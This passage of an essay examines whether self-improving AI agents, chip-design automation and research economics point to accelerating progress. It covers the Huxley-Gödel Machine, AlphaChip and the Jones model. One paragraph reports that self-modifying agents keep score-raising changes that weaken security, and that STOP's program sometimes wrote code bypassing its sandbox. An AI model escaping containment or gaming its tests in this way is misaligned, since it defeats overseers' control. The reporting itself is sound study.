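| | Own tests passed | Child 1 | Child 2 | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |

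In this invented example, A is the better coder, but B has produced better successors, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B as the next parent. Random variation in the choice also gives agents with few tests a chance. To check the measure, the researchers removed the tests most directly connected with each agent's best descendant, so that the prediction would not include the answer. The correlation was then 0.78 on the SWE-bench problems and 0.63 on Polyglot. But a new agent has no descendants, so its clade score is its own score until the system has done some work modifying it.

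The system can edit an agent's code and prompts, while the language models, the tests and the clade rule stay fixed. It also separates testing from modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every new agent a full block of tests, even if it fails the first nine, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after each test what to do next. Wang and colleagues compared three systems from the same starting agent, with up to 800 tests each:

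| System | SWE-bench subset, from 40.0% | Processor-hours | Polyglot, from 20.3% | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The last two systems' scores differ by only 3.4 points, which is two problems on the 60-problem SWE-bench subset. The difference in processor time is much larger, but all three systems were allowed the same number of tests, so much of the reduction probably comes from starting a new job as soon as a processor becomes free. The hours also exclude the language models' computation. A more efficient search would reduce the computation needed for every improvement, including the first, but it would not make later improvements take less computation than earlier ones.

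### Does each new agent take less work?

The Huxley-Gödel Machine requires more tests for each new agent as a run continues. It creates another agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 10 agents, it needs a total of about 46 tests before creating another, and with 50 it needs about 680. Early in a run, it needs about 8 more tests for each new agent, but by the fiftieth agent it needs about 23. The rule allows about 55 agents after 800 tests and about 220 after 8,000.

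The researchers chose this schedule, so it doesn't measure how hard improvement becomes. But because of it, the score would seem to rise more steadily when plotted against the number of agents than against the number of tests. Even if every new agent raised the score by the same amount, each additional point would take more tests than the last.

A longer run gives a rough idea of what happens from a higher starting point. Using all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the system improved an agent from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent in 8,000 tests, or 976 tests per point, compared with 48 in the shorter run. The two runs aren't successive stages of one process, and the longer one also needs more tests to measure an agent accurately. But the increase in tests per point is at least consistent with rising effort, and Wang and colleagues say that a stronger starting agent makes further improvement harder.

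They also prove that a search with perfect knowledge of the clade measure could reproduce the choices of a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every modification uses exactly one unit of it. Because the last assumption fixes the effort per modification, the theorem provides no evidence on whether later modifications take less effort or more.

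### Making the improver editable

In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that most self-improving agents still depend on fixed self-improvement loops designed by people. They think these loops generalise poorly across subjects and are unlikely to keep pace as agents become more capable. They propose that agents should instead assess their own abilities, decide what and how to learn, and use their experience to revise those decisions.

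*Hyperagents* (2026) is a partial step towards programs that change their own method of improvement. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which decides how to change the program, and it can edit both. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, better coding helps with self-modification because self-modification is a coding task, but getting better at judging essays would not help an agent edit its own code. A hyperagent can improve its editing procedure separately, so the task and the editing don't need to draw on the same skill. It uses the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection process, in which successful agents in an archive serve as starting points for later ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains in several domains to this approach.

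An editable meta agent can make recursive gain possible in more kinds of work, but EURISKO's heuristics were editable too. Researchers could test whether the editing procedure gets better by giving an early and a late meta agent the same budget, the same task agent and a task that neither has seen.

Researchers have continued to develop these designs, including in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). Other programs change themselves during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which extends its own scaffold, especially its tools, while repairing software. This could avoid a long search beforehand, but a tool made for one repair reduces the effort of later repairs only if it is useful in them too.

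### The fixed model and the outside test

The language model limits what a better scaffold can achieve. Wang and colleagues tested their best agent on 207 problems not used in its development. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 40.1 per cent of them, while the initial agent solved 34.8 per cent. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the stronger GPT-5 raised the best agent's score to 48.8 per cent. Self-modification therefore added 5.3 points, and the new model added a further 8.7. People at OpenAI had built that model outside the self-modification loop.

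A scaffold can also affect how much a new model helps. Zhang and colleagues' original agent scored 20 per cent on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 per cent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their best modified agent scored 50 per cent with the older model and 59.5 per cent with the newer one. Improvements to the scaffold can therefore remain useful when the model changes. The agents did not train the next model in any of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues left that for later work because of the computation it would take.

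People also choose the test, and a program that selects changes by test results does not protect anything the test leaves out. It will keep a change that raises the coding score even if the change makes the code harder to understand or less secure. Zhang and colleagues warn that such faults could grow over successive generations. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change so that people could inspect it. Isolation also needs checking when a program writes its own code. The STOP researchers measured how often their program produced code that bypassed a sandbox, the barrier meant to contain it.

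## Automated chip design and the cost of each generation

Engineers design chips with software, and the new chips go into faster computers that run the next version of that software. This loop has continued for about half a century, which makes chip design the favourite precedent for people who expect machines to speed up their own development. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years, according to IEEE's *Design Productivity*.

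A faster computer doesn't guarantee a quicker design, because the next chip is also bigger. According to *Design Automation Technology Roadmap* (2015), the running time of many design programs grows faster than the size of the design. Suppose the time grows with the square of the number of gates, the circuits that carry out single logical operations. A chip with twice as many gates then needs four times the computation, so a computer twice as fast would still take twice as long as before. Dividing the chip into ten equal parts would cut the total computation to a tenth, but somebody has to find a good way to divide it.

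### From drawing transistors to connecting blocks

In the early 1970s, engineers drew the shapes of transistors and wires by hand. Placement and routing programs later took over the drawing. Engineers chose the gates and listed the connections between them, and the program computed where each gate should go and which path each wire should take.

Logic synthesis then took over most of the choice of gates. Engineers now describe what the circuit should do at each clock tick, in a language that looks much like a programming language, and a synthesis program turns the description into gates. A line that adds two 32-digit binary numbers becomes about 160 gates in the simplest design, five for each digit.

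Design teams also began to reuse blocks, such as a memory controller or a whole processor, that they had designed earlier or bought from another company. This is library learning, except that people choose what to store. More recently, designers have also used machine learning for the placement step, where a program can learn from earlier chips as well as follow rules that people wrote.

### Three hundred times as many gates per designer

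The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a long-running forecast by chip industry experts, tried to measure the value of such changes by the number of gates one designer can complete in a year. The figures in its *Design* (2011) start in 1990, when designers began to work from written descriptions, so they leave out the savings from earlier automation.

| Year | Change in tools or methods | Gates per designer-year | Gain |
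|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | Design teams do their own automatic placement and routing | 5,550 | ×1.4 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from description to layout | 9,090 | ×1.6 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | ×4.4 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | ×1.4 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 | ×1.6 |
| 2003 | Integrated tools for checking designs | 125,000 | ×1.4 |
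| 2005 | Modelling of hardware and software together | 200,000 | ×1.6 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 | ×3 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores on one chip | 1,200,000 | ×2 |

Productivity rose 300-fold in 21 years, or about 31 per cent a year. The three kinds of reuse together account for a factor of 18, and the identical cores, which are also copies of one design, raise that to 37. Everything else together accounts for a factor of 8. The 1993 gain came from moving an existing tool from the chip manufacturers to the design teams, and the 1995 gain came from a change in how engineers worked. Copying contributed the most in this count, although *Design Automation Technology Roadmap* names design languages and synthesis as the most notable advances. The count begins when synthesis was already coming into use.

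Measuring design productivity by the number of gates overstates the gains from copying. A second identical core doubles the number of gates for almost no extra design work, but it is only useful if programmers can divide their software between the two cores. ITRS acknowledged that much of the improvement in hardware productivity came from filling chips with cores and memory that needed additional software to work. By its estimate, software added $14.1 million to the $25.7 million cost of designing the hardware of a typical chip for portable devices in 2011, so some of the human work had moved from hardware design to software.

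### The design productivity gap

If the number of transistors doubles every two years, the worked example's *d* is 2 for each two-year generation. Productivity growth of 31 per cent a year gives a *p* of about 1.7. The tools therefore raised productivity quickly, but not as quickly as the number of transistors grew, so designing every gate on a full chip would have taken about 16 per cent more human work in each generation, or nearly five times as much after 21 years. ITRS called this shortfall the design productivity gap. Another ITRS chapter described a worse case, in which productivity rises by only 42 per cent per generation of manufacturing technology instead of the 100 per cent needed to keep up.

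Design teams could fill the extra space with memory and reused blocks, which take little new design work, instead of hiring five times as many people. The share of newly designed logic could therefore shrink. Because the teams were also changing what they attempted, it is hard to say whether a generation took more effort than the last.

ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that the roadmap's example of a low-power chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million to design. That would pay for about 32 designer-years at the wages and tool prices in the 2011 edition. The roadmap's example chip for portable devices in 2011 had 48.9 million gates, which comes to 41 designer-years at 1.2 million gates per designer-year.

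| | 2001 | 2011 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates in the example chip | about 3 million | 48.9 million | 1,995.5 million |
| Gates per designer-year | 91,000 | 1.2 million | 95 million |
| Human work in designer-years | about 32 | 41 | 21 |

Over the first ten years, the number of gates rose about sixteenfold, while human work rose by only a quarter. The comparison is rough, since the two chips had different purposes and the first gate count comes from dividing a cost estimate. Still, it suggests work per chip stayed fairly level while work per gate fell by more than 90%.

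ITRS forecast that the human work needed to design its example chip would fall by about half over the next 15 years, because productivity would grow 79-fold while the chip grew 41-fold. The forecast relied on tools that did not yet exist. The last of these, due in 2025 and expected to triple productivity, was a specification precise enough for software to design and check the chip from it. Because the forecast assumes that each new tool will arrive on time, it isn't evidence that tools make the next tool easier to build.

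### What a chip would have cost without the tools

In the ITRS cost model's most quoted result, hardware design for a hypothetical 2011 chip costs $25.7 million, but would have cost about $7.7 billion without the innovations made since 1993. The 2001 edition gives $15 million with the new tools and $342 million without them.

The model calculates these larger figures by multiplying the actual cost by the estimated gain in productivity, so they are only as accurate as that estimate. Productivity had risen almost 23-fold by 2001, and 23 times $15 million is about $345 million. By 2011 it had risen 300-fold, and 300 times $25.7 million is $7.71 billion. The model also assumes that a company would still have designed the same chip with 1990's methods. That would have taken about 12,000 designer-years, so the company would have built something simpler or nothing at all.

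The productivity estimates are uncertain. ITRS asked the market-research firm Gartner/Dataquest to measure designers' productivity and to judge how much each innovation had added. A Japanese working group separately estimated productivity for 1999 at 360,000 gates per designer-year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, roughly 6 and 12 times the Gartner/Dataquest figure. Since the two groups' estimates for a single year differ by that much, the steps of 40 or 60 per cent in the table can't be very precise.

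Semico (2011), a market-research firm, reported that people at that year's main conference on design automation were increasingly dissatisfied with the cost chart. Several people there said the chart drew on one company's inputs and a single design. Semico considered the data accurate but complained that people presented them without the caveats.

In *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, Kahng, Lee and Li measured tools more directly by running four versions of a leading placement and routing program, released between 2010 and 2015, on the same circuits. On three small designs for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, the oldest version used 13 per cent more wire than the newest, and its chips consumed 9 per cent more power. On a newer 28-nanometre process, the two older versions couldn't produce an acceptable layout for the one design tested, leaving more than 5,000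 violations of the manufacturing rules.

So five years of development brought modest gains on familiar work, and much of the effort apparently went into keeping up with new manufacturing rules. The researchers warn that their test cases were small and far from comprehensive. The results reflect both *p* and *d*, since a tool that had not changed would have failed on the next generation of chips.

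### Cheaper transistors, dearer chips

Under the ITRS model, a year of one designer's work in 1990 cost about $281,000 in wages and tools and produced 4,000 gates, or roughly $70 per gate. By 2011 the design cost had fallen to about 53 cents per gate. The manufacturing cost of each function on a chip also fell, historically by 25 to 30 per cent a year.

The design cost of a leading chip still rose. CDRinfo's *28nm SoC Development Costs Doubled From The 40nm Node* reports estimates by Semico that the cost doubled from the 40-nanometre generation to the next, at 28 nanometres. The consultancy International Business Strategies later estimated the cost of an advanced design at about $51 million at 28 nanometres, $298 million at 7 nanometres and $542 million at 5 nanometres. Its estimates are for large, ambitious chips, so they don't continue the ITRS series.

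Semico also estimated that the cost of repeatedly designing the same type of advanced chip at 45 nanometres would fall by 12.7 per cent a year, halving in about five years. Experience makes a familiar design cheaper to repeat, but the first design of the next generation still cost twice as much. The trend in design costs therefore depends on whether one tracks repeat designs or only the newest chips.

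Design & Reuse's *SoC Silicon and Software Design Cost Analysis*, which summarises the same research, says the cost of fitting reused blocks together was also rising, by 77 per cent a year. A 20-nanometre chip priced at $20 would have to sell about 9.2 million units to break even, so only products with very large markets could justify the newest process.

Manufacturers also stopped getting the full benefit of each generation. Kahng and colleagues found that from 2007 the density of transistors in leading products grew by a factor of only 1.6 per generation, although the manufacturing process allowed a doubling. After five generations at those rates, a chip would have about a third of the density the process allowed. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* attributes the shortfall partly to limits on which patterns manufacturers can print and how small they can make the wiring.

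### AlphaChip learns to arrange a chip

Tools that learn might improve from chip to chip without anybody rewriting them. Google's AlphaChip, the best-known attempt, decides where the large components of a chip should go, a task called floorplanning. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues wrote in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that this task had required months of intense work by engineers, and that their method did it in under six hours.

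AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places macros, which are large components such as memory blocks, one at a time. A conventional program then arranges clusters of the smaller components around them. The finished layout gets a penalty based on the length of the wires, how densely the parts are packed and how congested the wiring would be. AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error that adjusts its neural network to make layouts with low penalties more likely.

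The network can practise on older chips before it starts on a new one. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that an untrained network needed 48 hours on one public processor design to approach what a practised network produced in 6. For their main results, they gave the network 48 hours of practice. If practice saves 42 hours on every block, the total time saved exceeds the practice time by the second block. This part of AlphaChip most resembles the argument that each step takes less effort, because earlier work makes later work quicker.

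Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the version of its TPU AI chip sent for manufacture in August 2020. It used 15 in the next version, in September 2021, and 25 in the one after that, in October 2022. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says this shortened the design cycle. Both gaps between versions were 13 months, despite the increase in AlphaChip layouts. The dates alone don't show generations arriving faster, but a company's schedule depends on much besides floorplanning.

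### The dispute over AlphaChip

Andrew Kahng and his colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested AlphaChip on public designs. In their first results, published in 2023, it did no better than older methods. Goldie and colleagues replied that Kahng's team had left out the practice stage, which they compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also said the team had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and relied on outdated manufacturing processes.

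The San Diego group then repeated the work with most of these objections in mind. The revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) uses the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024. The group ran ten times as many collection processes as before, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs for 7-nanometre processes. They also completed the layouts with commercial software to measure the final wiring and speed.

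The main comparison was with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, but early on it also accepts some that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. The results for BlackParrot, a large processor design, on a 7-nanometre process were among the least favourable to AlphaChip. Lower is better for both wire length and timing shortfall, the total amount by which signals arrive too late.

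| Method | Wire in the final layout | Timing shortfall | Hours | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with practice | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 | about 19,600 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 | about 780 |
| Commercial tool | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 0.65 | about 5 |
| Human experts | 6.5 m | 357 ns | under 12 | |

The processor-hours follow the researchers' rule of counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Across nine combinations of design and manufacturing process, annealing got the best cost score in six and the practised AlphaChip in two, but AlphaChip beat annealing on timing in six. Human experts took less than 12 hours for each design, far less than the months in Google's original claim. Those months may include many rounds of revision with other engineers that the test left out.

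Practice may not always save time. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip on three versions of one processor, networks with and without practice took about the same time to reach a good layout. Practice did help with the largest test, a design with 532 macros, where training without it failed. The practised network succeeded after 189 hours, compared with 55 hours for a version a quarter of the size, but annealing still got a better score in 10 hours.

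AlphaChip improves a cost score that is a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 good layouts by score and by their final measurements. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length and 0.09 for the timing shortfall. In the BlackParrot test, the human experts had a much worse score than AlphaChip (1.186 against 0.908) but produced a better chip. A program can therefore keep improving its score without getting better at designing chips. *PPAPlace* (2026) is a more recent attempt to improve placement using objectives that span several design stages.

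Igor Markov, a specialist in chip design, published a critique in 2024 that compared Google's claims with the San Diego study and an unpublished study done inside Google, and he accused the AlphaChip team of questionable research practices. Goldie and colleagues deny this and object that Markov did not disclose that he had co-written the unpublished study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated the original paper, which it had published, and reviewed it again. In September 2024 it published an addendum that Goldie and colleagues regard as upholding their work.

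Nobody outside Google can settle whether AlphaChip was the best method for Google's own chips, because the TPU designs are secret. Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1 in a blind internal comparison in 2020, with a few ties, but the tools' licences forbid them to publish the details. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by an outside group as of November 2025. Google's continued use of the layouts is good evidence that they were fit for production, but annealing might still have done as well with less computation.

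Even if AlphaChip worked perfectly, it would automate only floorplanning, which is one part of chip design. Kahng and colleagues describe a US government programme that aimed to cut the design time of a complex chip from 130 weeks to 30. If floorplanning took eight of those 130 weeks and became instantaneous, the project would still take 122 weeks.

### Agents that write circuits

Language models can help with more of the job because engineers describe circuits in text. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, a 2025 benchmark by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, tests models on 783 tasks that involve writing, correcting and checking such descriptions. The best models then available wrote correct circuits on the first attempt at most 34 per cent of the time, and had particular trouble reusing existing circuits and checking them. Coding models have improved a great deal since, so the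 results are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to what models can do now.

In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had turned a 219-word description into a finished layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. Design Conductor covers many more stages of chip design than AlphaChip. But engineers have published many processors of this type, and the layout was for an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, so nobody could manufacture the chip to test it. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve changed only one arithmetic circuit, but in a chip meant for production.

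Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to have AI design chips that would train better AI, which would then design the next chips. The chip designer's output would become an input to its own further work, which Yudkowsky thought was missing from Engelbart's laboratory. The plan is not evidence about *p* or *d*. Sunehag's criterion could test it if the count of work included the engineers' hours as well as the processors'.

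### Checking and manufacturing

The 2011 chapter calls verification, the work of checking that a design does what it should, "a bottleneck that has now reached crisis proportions". Even a small circuit can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A circuit that adds two 32-digit binary numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. Engineers therefore combine selected tests with mathematical proofs about parts of the design. They also have to check how each new block interacts with the others, so a program that produces circuits faster can leave them with more to verify.

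Errors cost much more to fix in a chip than in a program. A programmer can correct a mistake and run the new version within minutes, but a chip company has to pay for a new set of masks, the patterns used to print the circuit, and wait for the factory again. The one-off costs of manufacture run to millions of dollars. The company therefore has to check the design almost completely before sending it to the factory, which is one reason AlphaChip's developers had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust.

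ITRS described manufacturing times in weeks, and design and verification times in months or years. Design and verification therefore limited the speed of each generation for most of this history, but automation could change that. Manufacturing would then set a minimum time per generation, like the 30-day training run in the worked example. If design and verification take 100 weeks and manufacturing takes 12, reducing design and verification to zero would make the whole process only about nine times as fast.

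### People chose each new level

Chip design is the best example so far of tools that kept up a high *p* for a long time. EURISKO's progress faded within one program's lifetime, but chip designers' productivity kept rising for two decades, through a series of quite different methods. It took a 300-fold increase in productivity to keep the human work on an example chip roughly level, and the most advanced chips still became more expensive to design.

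The analogy is weakest where one level of automation gave way to the next. People, rather than placement or synthesis programs, decided that engineers should stop choosing gates and proposed a market in ready-made blocks. They noticed which task took up most of their time and wrote software for it or found a way to avoid it. Newer computers ran the tools faster, which would satisfy the first half of Sunehag's test, since engineers with older machines could not have produced the same chips. But people supplied the new methods, and keeping Moore's law going required more researchers.

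During the dispute over AlphaChip, Cheng and colleagues improved simulated annealing for their second study by adding a technique from 1994, in which 80 searches run side by side and the eight best periodically replace the rest. The new version gave similar or better results with a quarter of the processors. The technique reduced the machine work, but the annealing program did not find it, and using it has not made the program any more likely to find another.

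## Whether each further improvement needs more research

Moore's law continued because the chip industry kept adding researchers as well as improving its tools. Economists ask how fast research effort has to grow to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. Many use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. They can also use it to work out what would happen if the researchers were programs.

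### The Jones model

Let *A* be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of a piece of software, and let *L* be the research effort behind it. In the Jones model, the technology improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*),

where *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) expresses how much extra researchers help. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

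The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *θ* × *L*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. When *β* is positive, the same team achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year as the technology advances. If *β* is 0.5 and the team never changes, each doubling of *A* takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

Growth stays steady only if *L*^*λ* rises as fast as *A*^*β*. This fixes the ratio of the two growth rates, which economists call the return to research:

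*r* = *λ*/*β* = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *L*.

If *r* is 0.5, research effort has to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep the technology growing by 2 per cent. By the time *A* has doubled, *L* has quadrupled, so the next doubling takes as long but needs four times as much work. A higher *r* makes the work rise more slowly, but even when *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

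### When the researchers are programs

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and that *A* is the efficiency of their software. Doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* in the Jones equation gives a rate of progress proportional to *A*^(1−*β*+*λ*). Each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates when *λ* is larger than *β*, which means *r* is above 1.

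The table shows two invented cases. Both assume that every AI researcher has the same ability and that the first doubling takes 12 months and 100 researcher-years.

| Doubling | Months (*λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5) | Researcher-years | Months (*λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.5) | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 100 | 12 | 100 |
| 2nd | 11.2 | 187 | 12.9 | 214 |
| 3rd | 10.4 | 348 | 13.8 | 459 |
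| 4th | 9.7 | 650 | 14.8 | 985 |
| 10th | 6.4 | 27,400 | 22.4 | 95,500 |

When *λ* is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last but 87 per cent more research work, because twice as many researchers work for 93 per cent as long. When *λ* is 0.4, each doubling takes about 7 per cent more time. The work rises steeply in both cases, but progress accelerates only when *λ* is 0.6. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't by itself show that automated research would slow down.

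The work per doubling would fall only if *λ* were larger than 1 + *β*. Even if ideas got no harder to find, this would require that doubling the number of researchers more than double the speed of research. That is implausible for researchers who work side by side.

Measuring machine work in processor-hours changes the result again. Because the number of chips is fixed, processor-hours per doubling fall by 7 per cent, as elapsed time does in the first case. Researcher-years per doubling rise by 87 per cent, but the computation needed for each one halves with every doubling.

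For elapsed time, the worked example's growth in difficulty *d* is 2^*β*, or 1.41 in both cases. Its productivity gain *p* is 2^*λ*, which is 1.52 in the first case and 1.32 in the second. A small difference in how well researchers work in parallel can decide whether progress speeds up, so the estimates of *λ* and *β* need to be accurate.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. For each field, they looked for a measure of progress and a measure of research effort. They often measured effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then divided the technology's proportional growth rate by research effort to get research productivity.

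Their leading example was semiconductors, where they calculated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since density kept doubling about every two years, research productivity has fallen by roughly the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that technologies from agriculture to semiconductors need more and more research to keep growing steadily.

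Over about four decades, the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Chip density doubled some twenty times in that period, so the return to research, measured as doublings of density per doubling of researchers, was roughly 20 ÷ 4, or about 5. Chip research therefore became much less productive while its return stayed far above 1.

The threshold of 1 applies only when *A* is measured so that doubling it doubles the research effort, as it did in the example with AI researchers. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't supply twice as many chip designers, so a return above 1 doesn't mean that chips could have sustained their own acceleration. The value of *r* also depends on how *A* is measured, since using the square of chip density would double both the growth rate and *r*.

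The return looks much lower for the whole US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 0.27, while Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32. If *r* is 0.27, research effort grows about thirteenfold each time productivity doubles.

Critics object mainly to the measures of research. Bloom and colleagues measured research in the US economy by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. But a college graduate of 1949 is hard to compare with one of 2015, and the investment figures may leave out much of the research that raises productivity. Bloom and colleagues themselves left out the falling price of light because they couldn't find a way to count all the research behind it, which included work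 on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Guzey and colleagues argued in 2021 that the results change under other reasonable measures of research, especially for Moore's law.

Erdil and colleagues then tested whether the US figures show that research effort affects productivity at all. They estimated *r* at about 0.25, close to the original estimate, but could not reject the possibility that *λ* is zero (*p* = 0.13). Because research effort and productivity both rose smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, the 67 years of data provide only about as much information for separating *λ* from *β* as three independent observations would.

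This result shows that the data can't establish whether more researchers kept productivity growing or whether it would have grown anyway. It doesn't show that research is useless. There are good reasons to think research matters, but they have to come from outside these data, and they don't give a precise value for *r*.

### Estimates for software and AI

Software is closer to the case of AI researchers, because more efficient software can directly increase the number of programs the same chips can run. The best data Erdil and colleagues found were for Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers have improved for years. They measured efficiency by how much less computation Stockfish needed to play at a given strength, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day.

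Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so dividing the growth rates gives an *r* of 2.4. A fuller statistical model gives only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rates works only when both are steady. If the number of tests had stayed level while the engine improved, the same method would have given an infinite *r*. With the fuller model's values (*λ* = 0.39 and *β* = 0.48), each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the last if testing grew in proportion to efficiency. But the estimate of 0.83 is too uncertain to rule out an *r* of 1.

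For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an overall rate of progress. They combined it with the number of people publishing in each field and deliberately vague starting assumptions about *λ* and *β*.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of *r* | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
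| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

(SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The reinforcement learning figure measures how little practice a program needs.)

A field can progress quickly without having a high return to research. Efficiency doubled about eight times as fast in computer vision as in linear programming, but the central estimates of *r* for the two fields are fairly close. Computer vision attracted new researchers much faster, so a good part of its speed came from extra effort.

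All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges include returns below 1. Only the range for SAT solvers stays above 1, and its data are perhaps the weakest. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers was derived by combining the usual rate for Moore's law with a statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. The ranges also assume that the model is right and that the number of authors is a good measure of effort. If growing computing power for experiments also drove progress, the number of authors understates the growth in effort and the true *r* is lower.

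In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used the same kind of comparison to ask whether, once AI systems could fully automate AI research, better software alone could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Published estimates of how long AI software takes to double in efficiency ranged from 25 days for the video game Dota to about 16 months for training image-recognition systems.

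Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models. One analysis found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. Another found that the cost of running one halved about every 3.6 months. The first figure leaves out later improvements such as better prompting and scaffolds, while the second includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They chose a figure between the two, about 6 months.

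Efficiency that doubles every 6 months quadruples in a year, so *r* is above 1 if research effort grows less than fourfold in that time. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing. If so, fully automated research would accelerate in their model. They also thought that new abilities, which are harder to measure, might matter more than efficiency, so their comparison could understate progress.

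Even so, the choice of fields may make the results look too favorable, because people tend to study the efficiency of software that has visibly improved. In an analysis of algorithms of all kinds, which Eth and Davidson also cite, nearly half of the algorithm families had essentially no improvement in efficiency for decades. Headcount also leaves out the rapid growth in computing power for experiments, as it does in the estimates for the other fields.

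### Is one more point of capability worth enough research?

Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort and don't assume that AI does all the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three linked elasticities is above 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent.

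| Link in the chain | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research: how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises | 1 | Both have roughly tripled each year |
| How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable | Unknown | Hardly any direct evidence |
| How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient | 6.5 | The relation between ECI and training computation |

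For the last link, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e*^ECI, so 1 per cent more capability is about a hundredth of an ECI point. Algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient therefore add about 0.065 points, and a whole point takes a roughly 15 per cent improvement. Since the return to research is 1, that extra point has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent, or the next improvement will be smaller. The unknown link must therefore be above 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15.

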